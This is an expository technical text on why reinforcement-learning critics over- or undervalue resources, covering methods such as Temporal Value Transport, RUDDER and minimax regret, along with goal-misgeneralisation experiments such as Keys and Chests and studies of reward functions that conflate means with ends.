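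Comparing spending rules by gathering more experience can be very slow. Howitt and Özak report that in an earlier study by Allen and Carroll, simulated consumers needed about 4 million periods to find a good rule reliably by trying each one. Howitt and Özak's method instead compares the utility of one more unit of spending in one period with its discounted utility in the next. If an extra dollar would have been more useful later, the consumer spent too much and adjusts the rule. Within 500 periods, with a probability above 0.9, the resulting rule left consumers worse off than the best rule by less than 0.5% of consumption. Because the method learns from the marginal value of money, a generally good period does not by itself make overspending look wise.

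### A test for mispricing

To find out whether a critic overvalues a resource, a researcher can compare the critic's estimates with what happens when the agent starts with and without it. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a state that the agent reaches in ordinary use, and make a copy that differs only in one unit of the resource.
2. Run the agent many times from each version, without further training, and subtract the average discounted return without the extra unit from the average with it.
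3. Subtract the critic's two estimates in the same way, and compare the results.

Suppose the critic estimates a return of 14 with a coin and 6 without it, while the actual returns average 11.2 and 5.1. The critic values the coin at 8, but it is worth 6.1, so the overestimate is 1.9. The Atari studies similarly compared estimates with returns, but for whole states. Here, that comparison would give errors of 2.8 with the coin and 0.9 without it, and the error for the coin is the difference between them.

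The test needs many runs when returns vary widely. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, 5,000 independent runs from each state give each average a standard error of 0.07, and the difference a standard error of 0.1. With that many runs, the test would clearly detect an error of 1.9 but not one of 0.1.

Sharing random seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. For each run with the coin, the researcher does one without it and gives both the same random events, such as the same weather or jammed doors. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, 500 pairs give the same standard error of 0.1. The benefit is smaller if the coin soon leads the agent down a different path, because the two runs then have less in common. If the returns become negatively correlated, sharing seeds makes the comparison less precise.

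The runs must also match what the critic is supposed to estimate, with the same discount factor and treatment of time limits. For a Q-learning critic, the agent should always take the action with the highest estimate, without the random actions it takes during training. The test also requires restoring a state exactly, which is easy in most simulators but usually impossible for a physical robot or a real market. In those settings, a researcher could assign the resource at random at the start of each episode and compare the averages, though the results would be noisier.

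Maximisation bias can affect the researcher too. Someone who tests 50 resources and reports the one with the largest apparent error tends to exaggerate that error, because noise is part of what made it the largest. Repeating the test for that resource with fresh runs removes this bias.

The same test could check whether Q-learning overvalues versatile resources. A researcher could train agents in tasks that differ only in whether a coin buys one, two or ten equally good items, and measure the critic's error for the coin in each task. The coin's true value would be the same in all three. With independent errors and σ = 1, the average overestimate at the moment of spending should be 0, 0.56 and 1.54, respectively. Each trained critic has its own errors, so the researcher would have to average over many separately trained agents, not just many runs of one agent.

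## Why are resources sometimes valued too little?

Unlike the agent in the key-and-door example, agents in most tasks earn other rewards between acquiring a resource and using it. These rewards may vary so much between episodes that they hide the resource's contribution. Low estimates can also last longer than high ones, because an agent that assigns no value to a resource stops acquiring it and never gets the experience that would correct the estimate.

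### Apples between the key and the door

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-dimensional version of the key-and-door task. The agent first spends five seconds in two small rooms, where it can pick up a key but gets no reward for doing so. It then spends 30 seconds in an open field collecting apples worth 5 each. Finally, it needs the key to get through a locked door to a reward of 10. The agent takes 15 steps per second, so at least 450 steps separate the key from the door. Discounting the door's reward over those steps makes the key worth about 4 when the agent picks it up if γ = 0.998, and almost nothing if γ = 0.96.

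Even without discounting, the apples make the key's contribution hard to detect. Each of the field's 120 squares holds an apple with probability 0.3, so an agent that collects them all earns 180 on average, with a standard deviation of 25. The key adds only 10. With 50 episodes of each kind, the difference between the average returns with and without the key has a standard error of 5, so a contribution of 10 is only just detectable. An agent that picks up the key by chance in one episode out of twenty needs 1,000 episodes, on average, to get 50 with the key.

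An ordinary critic can't remove this noise. It can subtract the 180 that the agent expects from the apples, but when the agent picks up the key, nobody knows how many apples the field will hold. Hung and colleagues worked out how clearly the key's contribution shows in the actor's updates during the first phase. With γ = 1, the ratio of signal to noise is approximately

S / (C × apple variance + N)

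where S is the squared size of the average update, N is the noise that would remain without the apples, and C doesn't depend on reward. Once the apples dominate the noise, doubling their variance halves the ratio, and the agent needs twice as many episodes to get an equally reliable update.

To test this, they gave most apples no reward and made the rest worth more, which raised the variance without changing the average total. An agent with an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from step to step, learned to fetch the key when the variance was low, but its performance fell steadily as the variance rose from 25 to 361. In a separate comparison, they fixed the number of apples at 36, which kept the average at 180 but removed the variation. Learning suffered much more when the number varied, so the main obstacle was the unpredictability of the other rewards rather than their size.

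In the standard version of the task, the LSTM agent, the same agent with a separate memory, and the Reconstructive Memory Agent all failed to pick up the key reliably. The Reconstructive Memory Agent also learns to reconstruct what it observed, so that its memories keep useful details.

### Sending value back through memory

Hung and colleagues then gave the third agent an extra learning rule, *Temporal Value Transport* (TVT). At the door, nothing in view shows whether the agent has the key, so the critic learns to retrieve a memory of the first phase to predict the reward. TVT uses that retrieval as a link between the two moments. When the agent retrieves memories strongly enough at time t′, the rule adds

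0.9 × w(t) × V(t′ + 1)

to the reward for each earlier step t. Here w(t) is the share of attention on the memory from step t, and V(t′ + 1) is the critic's estimate just after the retrieval. If that estimate is 10 and 60% of the attention falls on picking up the key, the pick-up earns an extra 5.4. In an episode without the key, the estimate at the door is close to 0, so the rule adds almost nothing. The apples don't affect the transported amount, because the agent has already collected them.

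At first, the agent picked up the key by chance in a small fraction of episodes. From these episodes it learned to consult its memory at the door. With TVT, each memory retrieval then reinforced picking up the key, so the agent learned to fetch it. The version without TVT also learned to consult its memory at the door, but it had no way to pass the value it learned there back across the apple phase to the pick-up.

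The method also worked on longer chains. In one task, the agent needed a key to open a door, had to remember the colour of a square behind it, and later had to choose the matching square, with apple phases in between. In another, all the rewards at the door were negative: −1 with a red key, −10 with a blue key and −20 with no key. The red key was therefore worth 19 more than no key, and the agent trained with TVT learned to pick it up.

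Measured against the discounted return, TVT replaces undervaluation with overvaluation. Hung and colleagues measured this in a task where the agent has to find a coloured square and later pick out its match. Averaged over 20 episodes, the critic's estimate early in the episode was higher than the actual discounted return, because it included the transported reward. But at γ = 0.96 the discounted value of the final reward is almost 0 at that point, so the excess may bring the estimate closer to the undiscounted return, which the designers wanted the agent to maximise.

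The excess may not be the right size, however. The agent reads its memory through three channels that can each transport value separately, so a single step could in principle receive 2.7 times the value at the door. Transport can also reward earlier steps that had nothing to do with the outcome. On three standard tasks that didn't need TVT, the agent with it did as well as the agent without it on one and somewhat worse on the other two.

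### Moving the reward to the pick-up

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) changes when the agent receives reward. It trains an LSTM to predict the episode's total reward at every step, then gives the agent the change in that prediction as its reward.

Suppose the agent fetches the key in half of all episodes and always opens the door when it has it. The network predicts 5 at the start, 10 once the agent picks up the key, and 0 once it leaves without it. The new reward is therefore +5 for picking up the key, −5 for leaving it behind, and 0 for opening the door, because the prediction was already 10. Adding the initial prediction of 5 gives the original total of 10 or 0. If the last prediction is wrong, a correction at the end of the episode restores the original total. Because every episode keeps its original total, the best policies stay the same. TVT lacks this guarantee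 because it adds reward without removing any elsewhere, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out.

If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward after every step is 0, so a critic trained on the redistributed reward would give a value of 0 with or without the key. The key would still be as useful, but its worth would appear in the reward for picking it up. Anyone who measures a resource's worth by subtracting a critic's estimates should therefore check which rewards the critic was trained on.

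The prediction network can also miss the pick-up if the final state records that the agent has the key, because it can then predict the reward from that state alone. RUDDER reduces this risk by giving the network the changes between successive states, so the key appears in the input only when the agent picks it up.

In the corridor with a learning rate of 0.5, the number of trips TD learning needs to raise a key's value to a given level grows roughly in proportion to the key's distance from the reward. A key five steps away passes a value of 9 after 14 trips, and a key 50 steps away does so after about 113. The first value to reach the key shrinks exponentially with distance, from 0.31 at five steps to about 10⁻¹⁴ at 50. Until the estimate grows, almost any immediate reward will look better than the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues claim that TD learning needs exponentially many updates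 as the delay grows, which is too strong as a general statement. They also claim that with Monte Carlo learning, the number of states that a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" tests its method, RUDDER, on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, the agent makes 20 moves. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other start gives 50 immediately. Going up and then right resembles buying a tool, since an early loss leads to a larger total, 100 instead of 50. RUDDER learned significantly faster on all three tasks than every method it was compared with. In the tests that varied the delay before the reward, its advantage seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

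The Atari results were less clear. Adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 of 52 games and slowed it in 20. Final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. Scores were considerably higher in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In one of these, *Bowling*, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers acknowledge that the method takes extra time, works less well on very long sequences and may introduce misleading rewards.

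### Later methods

Both methods date from 2018, and researchers have since tried many other ways to connect a reward with its causes. Some of these estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In the apple task, a perfect model could be used to replay an episode without the key but with the same apples. The rewards from the apples would cancel out, so the two episodes' total rewards would differ by exactly 10. Sharing random seeds when testing a critic uses the same idea.

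*Look Back* (2026) trains a model for such comparisons and tests it on a simplified key-to-door task with random distractor rewards. Even on this task, a baseline that accounts for an episode's random events scored only 40.3%, with wide variation across five trials.

Another approach is to ask a language model which earlier events led to the reward. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026), the model reads the record of an episode and lists the contributing events with a weight for each. The method divides the reward in proportion to these weights. If collecting wood has a weight of 0.6 and building a workbench has a weight of 0.3, a reward of 9 becomes 6 for the wood and 3 for the workbench. The method can then divide the workbench's share among the events that led to it. Like RUDDER, it keeps the episode's total reward unchanged.

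They tested this in Crafter, a survival game where agents gather materials and make tools, and gave all the rewards for technology at the end of the episode. PPO scored about the same as random play. The new method did better, and its advantage over LaRe, another method that uses a language model, grew with episode length. The two scored similarly with a limit of 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps the new method scored about twice as much.

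Part of this gain probably comes from information about wood and tools that the language model had already learned in training. Corcoll and colleagues intend the method to use such information so that the agent doesn't have to learn every connection by trial and error. The method may help less in an environment with unfamiliar rules.

### When the agent can't see what it has

In Hung and colleagues' task, a black rectangle appears on the screen for one second after the agent picks up the key. After that, the agent must rely on memory to determine whether it has the key. Without that memory, a critic can assign the key no value.

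Suppose the agent brings the key in 30% of episodes, and γ = 1. If the critic's input at the door is the same with or without the key, it estimates 3 in both cases. TD(0) passes this estimate back through the states before the door, so picking up the key seems to add nothing. Monte Carlo returns with and without the key still differ by 10. If the state just after the pick-up shows that the key is no longer on the floor, a Monte Carlo learner can value that state correctly. TD(0) can do so only if every state on the way to the door also records whether the agent has the key.

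Information can be a hidden resource too. In the colour-matching task, the right square gives a reward of 10 and each of the three wrong ones gives 1, so guessing yields 3.25 on average. Knowing the colour is therefore worth 6.75 before discounting. The agent without TVT scored about 4.5 because it sometimes saw the coloured square by accident and could use that information, but it didn't learn to look for the square.

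Hung and colleagues found something similar in a task with three objects, each of which briefly showed a colour when touched. The colour indicated whether the object would later give a reward of 20 or −10. The agent without TVT kept moving into the same corner and touched about one object, while the agent with TVT usually touched all three.

### Why low estimates last

The stiff lock from earlier shows how a correct estimate can prevent an agent from improving. A key costs 2, and at the agent's 5% success rate, buying one is a loss. Once the agent learns this, it stops buying keys, so it can't practise on the lock.

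Suppose each attempt would raise the agent's success rate by one percentage point. After 15 attempts, with a total expected loss of 12, the rate would reach 20% and buying a key would break even. But if the agent only buys a key when experimenting at random, in one episode out of a hundred, those 15 attempts take about 1,500 episodes, and if it stops experimenting, it never makes them. The critic's low estimate is correct for the agent's current policy throughout, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't help.

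Bad luck can have the same effect on an agent that already has enough skill. If the agent turns the key correctly half the time, buying one brings an average profit of 3. Suppose the agent averages its results so far and always takes the action with the highest estimate, where not buying is worth 0. If its first key snaps, which happens half the time, its estimate for buying is −2 and it never buys again. An agent that starts with too high an estimate keeps buying while the results bring the estimate down, so designers sometimes start all estimates high or give agents a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions.

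Agents built on language models can face a related problem. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) warns that spreading the final reward evenly over all steps can suppress useful actions in failed attempts. An agent might choose the right tool, make a mistake ten steps later, and become less likely to choose that tool again. The paper's method adds information from the environment's immediate responses and from repeated failures. *T1* passes the final reward back without discounting and adds no reward for individual steps, so it relies on its critic to distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

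### Deliberate pessimism

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates reduces overestimation, but it can also make a resource look less useful than it is. This happens when it lowers the estimates for states with the resource more than the estimates for states without it. The reduction is likely to be larger in states that the agent has rarely visited, and these often include states with a resource that it seldom acquires.

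Suppose the two critics have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in states without a tool and 1 in states with it. On average, the lower of their two estimates is then too low by 0.06 without the tool and by 0.56 with it. In a single update, this understates the tool's worth by about 0.5, so a tool that adds 0.4 would look harmful. Bootstrapping can increase the error if the same difference recurs at later steps. An agent that can still act could reduce the error by getting the tool and using it more often, but the low estimate discourages this.

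An agent that learns only from recorded data can't try an action again to correct a low estimate. Conservative offline methods often lower the estimates for actions that are rare or absent in the data. Suppose picking up a key adds 10 to the total reward, and the method subtracts 20/√n from the estimate for an action that appears n times. If the data contains 400 pick-ups, the penalty is 1 and the key appears to add 9. If it contains only four, the penalty is 10 and the key appears worthless, even if all four pick-ups led to the full reward.

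The penalty protects the agent from errors like the overvalued loan request in an earlier section, which could keep an agent with $15 asking forever instead of earning 15 in the shop. But if the lender would agree, the agent could buy all 20 items one step later, for a discounted value of 19.8, so refusing to ask would lose 4.8. Since the data contains no loan requests, the designer can't tell from it which case applies. The right amount of pessimism depends on how likely the designer thinks each case is and how much value each mistake would lose.

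### Felling the trees too soon

A resource can also become worth more as the agent grows more skilled, and the agent may not adjust its behaviour in time. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied this in a grid world where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Standing trees are a resource because new trees appear faster when more are standing, and very slowly when none are left. The agent learns continuously, and nobody resets the environment after a mistake.

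At first, the agent acted randomly and rarely chopped down a tree, so there were usually ten standing. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees dropped. It kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained, and most of the 256 copies of the environment lost all their trees, which led to a long period of almost no reward. The agent then learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it mostly left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent still chopped down every tree, and none could grow back.

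The agent had to learn whether felling trees now is worth more than leaving them to produce new ones. Suppose eight trees produce 0.4 new trees per step, and felling a tree gives a reward of 1. Felling all eight at once yields 8. Felling only the new growth yields 0.4 per step indefinitely, which is worth 40 at γ = 0.99 but only 4 at γ = 0.9. The agent should therefore leave most of the trees standing if it is patient, but may be right to fell them all if it is not.

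Shah and colleagues call the collapse *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues something that was only correlated with the reward in training. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always helped, so its experience was consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible.

Learned value could also explain the collapse. One more standing tree is worth very little to a clumsy agent surrounded by trees, but it may be worth a great deal to a skilled agent with three trees left. The agent's early estimates would then have been roughly right for its old policy but far too low for its new one. Shah and colleagues measured how strongly the agent's actions favoured chopping, so this explanation is inferred from its behaviour.

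### Learning to save

The worth of savings can also be hard to discover. Howitt and Özak study consumers who earn no interest and can't borrow. In the main version of their model, yearly income is 0.7, 1.0 or 1.3, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Saving helps in a low-income year, when an extra unit of spending is especially useful.

One of their settings shows why experience can make saving look like a mistake. A consumer values next year's utility at 95% of this year's, and a little extra spending adds 1/c³ of utility per unit, where c is the amount already spent. In a normal year, a consumer who spends all their income has c = 1, so saving a little gives up 1 unit of utility per unit saved. The value of those savings depends on the following year.

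| Next year's income | Probability | Discounted usefulness of the saved unit | Gain from saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% | 2.77 | +1.77 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 1.3 | 20% | 0.43 | −0.57 |

The unit is worth 1.21 on average, so saving it is a good decision. In four years out of five, though, the consumer would have been better off spending it. Someone who tries saving for a few years and has no bad year may well conclude that saving isn't worthwhile.

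Allen and Carroll's 2001 study suggests that trial and error is a very slow way to find a good saving rule. Howitt and Özak report that consumers in the study chose among 400 rules that made spending a linear function of wealth. The consumers judged each rule by using it repeatedly and adding up the discounted utility, which amounts to Monte Carlo estimation. A rule counted as good if it came within 5% of the best possible result. The probability of finding one was about 75% with a million periods and at least 85% with 4 million, or 10,000 periods per rule. If a period is a year, no consumer lives nearly long enough to learn a good rule this way alone.

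Howitt and Özak's faster method, described earlier, adjusts the spending rule after each year using the figure in the last column of the table. That figure is still noisy, but the consumer doesn't have to evaluate hundreds of rules separately.

After 500 periods, over 90% of consumers were within 0.5% of the best rule, but most of the improvement came much earlier. In the main simulations, the share was above roughly 30–40% after 50 periods and about 80% after 250. Average losses fell to about 1% after 25 periods. When consumers also copied their neighbours, even without checking whether they were doing well, some groups reached a loss of 0.5% in under 100 periods. Howitt and Özak evaluated about 40,000 possible rules, a hundred times as many as Allen and Carroll, so a smaller search doesn't explain their method's success.

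The method requires more knowledge, because consumers have to know how useful an extra unit of spending would be at different levels, as well as their lowest and highest possible incomes. When income could fall as low as 0.1, learning took almost twice as long as in the other cases, even though Howitt and Özak accepted losses of up to 3%. Allowing consumers to borrow a little also slowed learning, perhaps because mistakes then mattered less.

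Howitt and Özak also found a reason people may never learn to save. In all but one of their main settings, spending everything left people better off than choosing at random from the rules that save at least some of the time. Someone who spends everything and experiments with saving will therefore generally be worse off at first, so the old habit will seem right. This resembles the problem with the stiff lock, because saving badly can be worse than not saving, even though saving well is better than either.

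Howitt and Özak's main simulations don't show how someone would break this habit, because every consumer starts with a rule that involves some saving and the method rejects changes that would end saving altogether. They report that relaxing these restrictions doesn't change the results dramatically. The habit also does much more harm when income can fall close to zero, since a consumer without savings then has almost nothing to spend in a bad year.

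## Do agents keep collecting a resource after it stops being useful?

While an agent is still learning, it can correct an overestimate of a resource's value more easily than an underestimate, because each attempt to use the resource lowers the estimate. Suppose the agent values standing at a door with the key at 10, and then someone welds the door shut. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to the door moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards 0, so after seven visits it has dropped to 4.78.

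Estimates for states further from the door take longer to fall, because the drop spreads back one state at a time. In the earlier example, the agent picks up the key four steps before it reaches the door. If every estimate starts at 10, TD(0) with γ = 1 doesn't bring the estimate for that state below 5 until episode 47. An ordinary TD learner can therefore keep fetching a useless key for dozens of episodes, even though it has never received a reward for holding keys.

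Once training has ended and the parameters are frozen, the agent no longer learns from failed visits to the door. It may still stop collecting keys, because its value estimates depend on the state. If training included welded doors and the agent's observations show the weld, the critic may value the key at 0 straight away. A frozen agent's behavior toward a useless resource depends largely on whether it trained in states where the resource was useless.

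### Keys and Chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a maze game. The agent picks up keys by walking over them, and opening a chest uses up one key. Only opening a chest gives a reward. The agent sees the maze as an image, with the keys it holds drawn in the top right corner. It trained with PPO at γ = 0.999 on mazes that had twice as many chests as keys.

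With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key opens a chest, so the agent should collect all the keys. The researchers then stopped training the agent and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless.

The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which were drawn in the corner of the image, and left chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this objective was easier to learn because picking up keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests, and the two were correlated in training.

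The result is good evidence that the agent collects extra keys, but it is hard to tell how much reward the agent loses by doing so. Its return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but the number of chests it could open may also have differed. A detour of 50 steps reduces the discounted value of a chest by only 5% at γ = 0.999, so unnecessary detours lose the agent little reward unless time runs out.

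### Shields without monsters

In Keys and Chests, the researchers changed the supply of keys, but in Monster Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent makes its own shields useless by destroying the monsters. The world is a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple gives a reward of 1. Colliding with a monster gives −1 unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent sees the whole grid and how many shields it has, and it can hold at most ten.

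While monsters remain, a shield can be worth more than the one point it saves, because a monster that hits an unprotected agent survives and can strike again. In one episode that Shah and colleagues illustrate, the agent lost 4 points in three steps. Once the last monster is gone, shields are worth nothing and the agent should concentrate on apples.

The researchers trained agents in episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. For each length they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight in 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained in 25-step episodes rarely encountered a world without them. In the 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples.

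Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained for 200. After the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests they mostly did so by accident. The agents trained for 25 steps picked up shields more often than this but did not always prefer them, so they had partly learned that shields matter only when there are monsters.

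The 25-step agents had received reward for apples and never for shields, so their training contained information about the difference. But preferring shields too strongly barely reduced their reward in episodes where monsters were nearly always around. They changed their environment by becoming competent, as the tree-felling agent in the previous section did. That agent was still learning and eventually recovered, but these agents could not.

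### Choosing levels that expose the mistake

An obvious remedy is to train the agent in situations where the resource is useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how many such situations an agent needs. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the true one. In its version of Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

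Standard training maximises the average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent always exists when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average return. Whether training finds such an agent depends on the network and the learning method.

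An alternative is to minimise the agent's largest *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An opponent chooses levels where the regret is high, and the agent trains on them. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly in each one, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. If training brings the maximum regret within 0.01 of 0, the agent's return is at most 0.01 below the best possible in any level, however rare.

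One study compared plain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed mix, with two regret-based methods. *Robust prioritised level replay* stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them again. *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to stored levels. With plain randomisation, agents still misgeneralised in Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels distinguished the intended goal from a proxy. Plain randomisation also needed about 10% in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner, but the regret-based methods worked there at 1%.

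These percentages vary widely between tasks. In a third maze, where the cheese is usually on a dish, plain randomisation was already enough at 1%. In CoinRun, a platform game where the agent must reach a coin, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place.

When given the exact regret, ACCEL worked in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The researchers calculated the exact regret by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which is rarely possible in realistic tasks. A practical substitute is to estimate regret by treating the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than plain randomisation in Keys and Chests.

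Estimating regret from the agent's best past return fails when the agent has never done well. Suppose a level has three chests worth 1 each and the agent has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is 2. The method then treats the level as mastered, although the agent still needs to train on it. The error affects distinguishing levels most because they have few chests, which makes high returns hard to achieve by chance.

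The opponent must also be able to find or create distinguishing levels. Level replay can only repeat levels that have already appeared. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even though the original mix had no distinguishing levels. This is encouraging for designers who don't know in advance which resource their agent will collect too much of, but they still have to include the relevant kinds of change, such as adding keys.

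### Does the critic overvalue the extra keys?

The agent's behaviour alone doesn't establish that it collects surplus keys because its critic overvalues them, as the linear critic in an earlier section did. PPO uses the critic only in training, so replacing the critic's output with random numbers afterwards wouldn't change any of the agent's moves.

Langosco and colleagues examined a critic in CoinRun. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right end of the level, and reaching it gave a reward of 10. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

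This critic had evidently learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin. To test whether the actor pursued the same goal, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent that sought the highest estimate would have stayed there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

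The actor and the critic shared most of their image-processing network and trained on the same episodes, but they behaved differently in the new situation. Training had done little to make them agree there. Once the agent reliably runs to the coin and the critic reliably predicts the reward, the TD errors are close to 0, so neither part changes much. No training episode continued beyond the wall, so nothing determined how either part should behave on the other side.

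Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for goal misgeneralisation, which checks whether pursuing some goal explains an agent's path better than following a simple fixed rule. In a grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went efficiently to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. The test can distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from plain failure, but it uses only the agent's path, so it doesn't show what a critic has learned.

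A researcher could measure how the critic values keys by taking images from the test mazes and comparing its estimates before and after adding one key to the agent's inventory. The estimate should rise by almost the value of a chest if the agent has fewer keys than there are closed chests, and stay the same otherwise. The paired-run test described earlier would show what the key is worth to this agent in each case.

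The agent sometimes tried to reach the keys drawn in its inventory, so adding a key there could raise the critic's value estimate because the network treats it as another key to fetch. Adding the key to the maze instead would help to check this. If the estimate rises equally in both cases, the critic may just be responding to the number of keys in the image.

| Critic's value for a surplus key | Does the agent collect surplus keys? | Most likely explanation |
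|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Yes | The actor learned a habit that the critic's estimates don't support |
| Well above 0 | Yes | Overvaluation may have caused the behaviour |
| Well above 0 | No | The actor learned the right behaviour despite the critic |

Even the second result would not prove that the overvaluation caused the behaviour, because the actor and the critic could have learned the same error separately. A further test is to choose actions using only the critic's estimates. At each step, the simulator tries every possible move, and the agent takes the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. If this agent also collects surplus keys, the critic's estimates are enough to produce the behaviour. If it goes straight to the chests, the problem is probably in the actor.

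The claim that Keys and Chests agents overvalue keys is plausible, but it remains an inference from their behaviour until someone runs these tests on several separately trained agents.

### When the reward itself pays for the means

In all these experiments, the reward was correct but the agent generalised badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the case where the reward function itself contains some of a state's value. More training doesn't help in that case, because it only makes the agent better at earning the wrong reward.

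The paper's example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. These are like waiting for work, holding a tool, and doing the job that the tool makes possible. Waiting gives a reward of 0 per step, holding the tool gives −1, and doing the job gives a large reward M. In each state, the agent can choose to move or stay.

If the agent chooses to move while waiting, it gets the tool with a small probability ε and otherwise keeps waiting. Moving on from the tool always leads to the job, and after the job the agent always goes back to waiting. The agent can also stay with the tool forever. It aims for the highest average reward per step.

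With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full round lasts 17 steps on average: 15 waiting, one with the tool and one on the job. The round earns −1 + 20 = 19, or 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. Staying with the tool forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

If we calculate the differential value of each state as in the section on average reward, and set the value of waiting to 0, the tool has a value of 16.76 and the job 18.88. Holding the tool reduces reward by 1 per step, but the tool's value is high because a reward of 20 is only one step away.

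Suppose the agent is trained on a mixture of reward and value,

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β (beta) is the share of value in the mixture. Marklund and colleagues call such a mixture *conflation*. The table gives the agent's average reward per step under the mixture for each of its two main options.

| Share of value, β | Mixed reward with the tool | Mixed reward for the job | Average from completing rounds | Average from staying with the tool |
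|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 |

At β = 0.1 the agent still does the job. At β = 0.2 it does better by holding the tool for ever, because the tool gives a reward on every step and the job gives one only every 17 steps, although each job reward is still almost eight times as large. The change happens at β ≈ 0.126.

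Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the exact condition. With r̂ for the mixed reward, the agent stays with the tool if r̂(tool) is greater than r̂(waiting) and

r̂(tool) > [r̂(waiting) + ε × r̂(job)] / (1 + ε)

When the job is rarer and its reward is larger, a smaller share of value is enough to keep the agent with the tool. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the agent stays with the tool once β exceeds about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, leads to the worst possible average reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

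The result requires a task in which states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can occupy a state with high value but below-average reward as often as it likes. If the agent always got the tool on the first try (ε = 1), a round would take only three steps, and with M = 20 no mixture would make it stay with the tool. The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur more widely, but acknowledge that reward functions in practice are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind.

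It also matters whether the reward function rewards holding a resource or acquiring it. A reward for every step of holding a key meets the second condition, since the agent can keep the key indefinitely. A reward for picking up a key meets it only if the agent can drop the key and pick it up again or find an endless supply of others.

### How value gets into a reward function

Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps deliberately, to speed up learning. These steps can also be rewarded by accident when a system learns its reward function from human choices. Suppose a person sees two short clips, one where the agent picks up a key and one where it walks past. They prefer the first because they know the key opens a door later. A common method of reward learning is based on the assumption that people compare only the rewards within each clip, so the learned function treats picking up a key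 as rewarding in itself.

Marklund and colleagues analyze an extreme case in which each clip contains a single step from the same starting state, and people judge it by the reward plus the value of the state where it ends. With unlimited comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant, which corresponds to β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the agent then stays with the tool whenever the job pays more than about 1.08. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the reward function learned from them is some mixture of reward and value.

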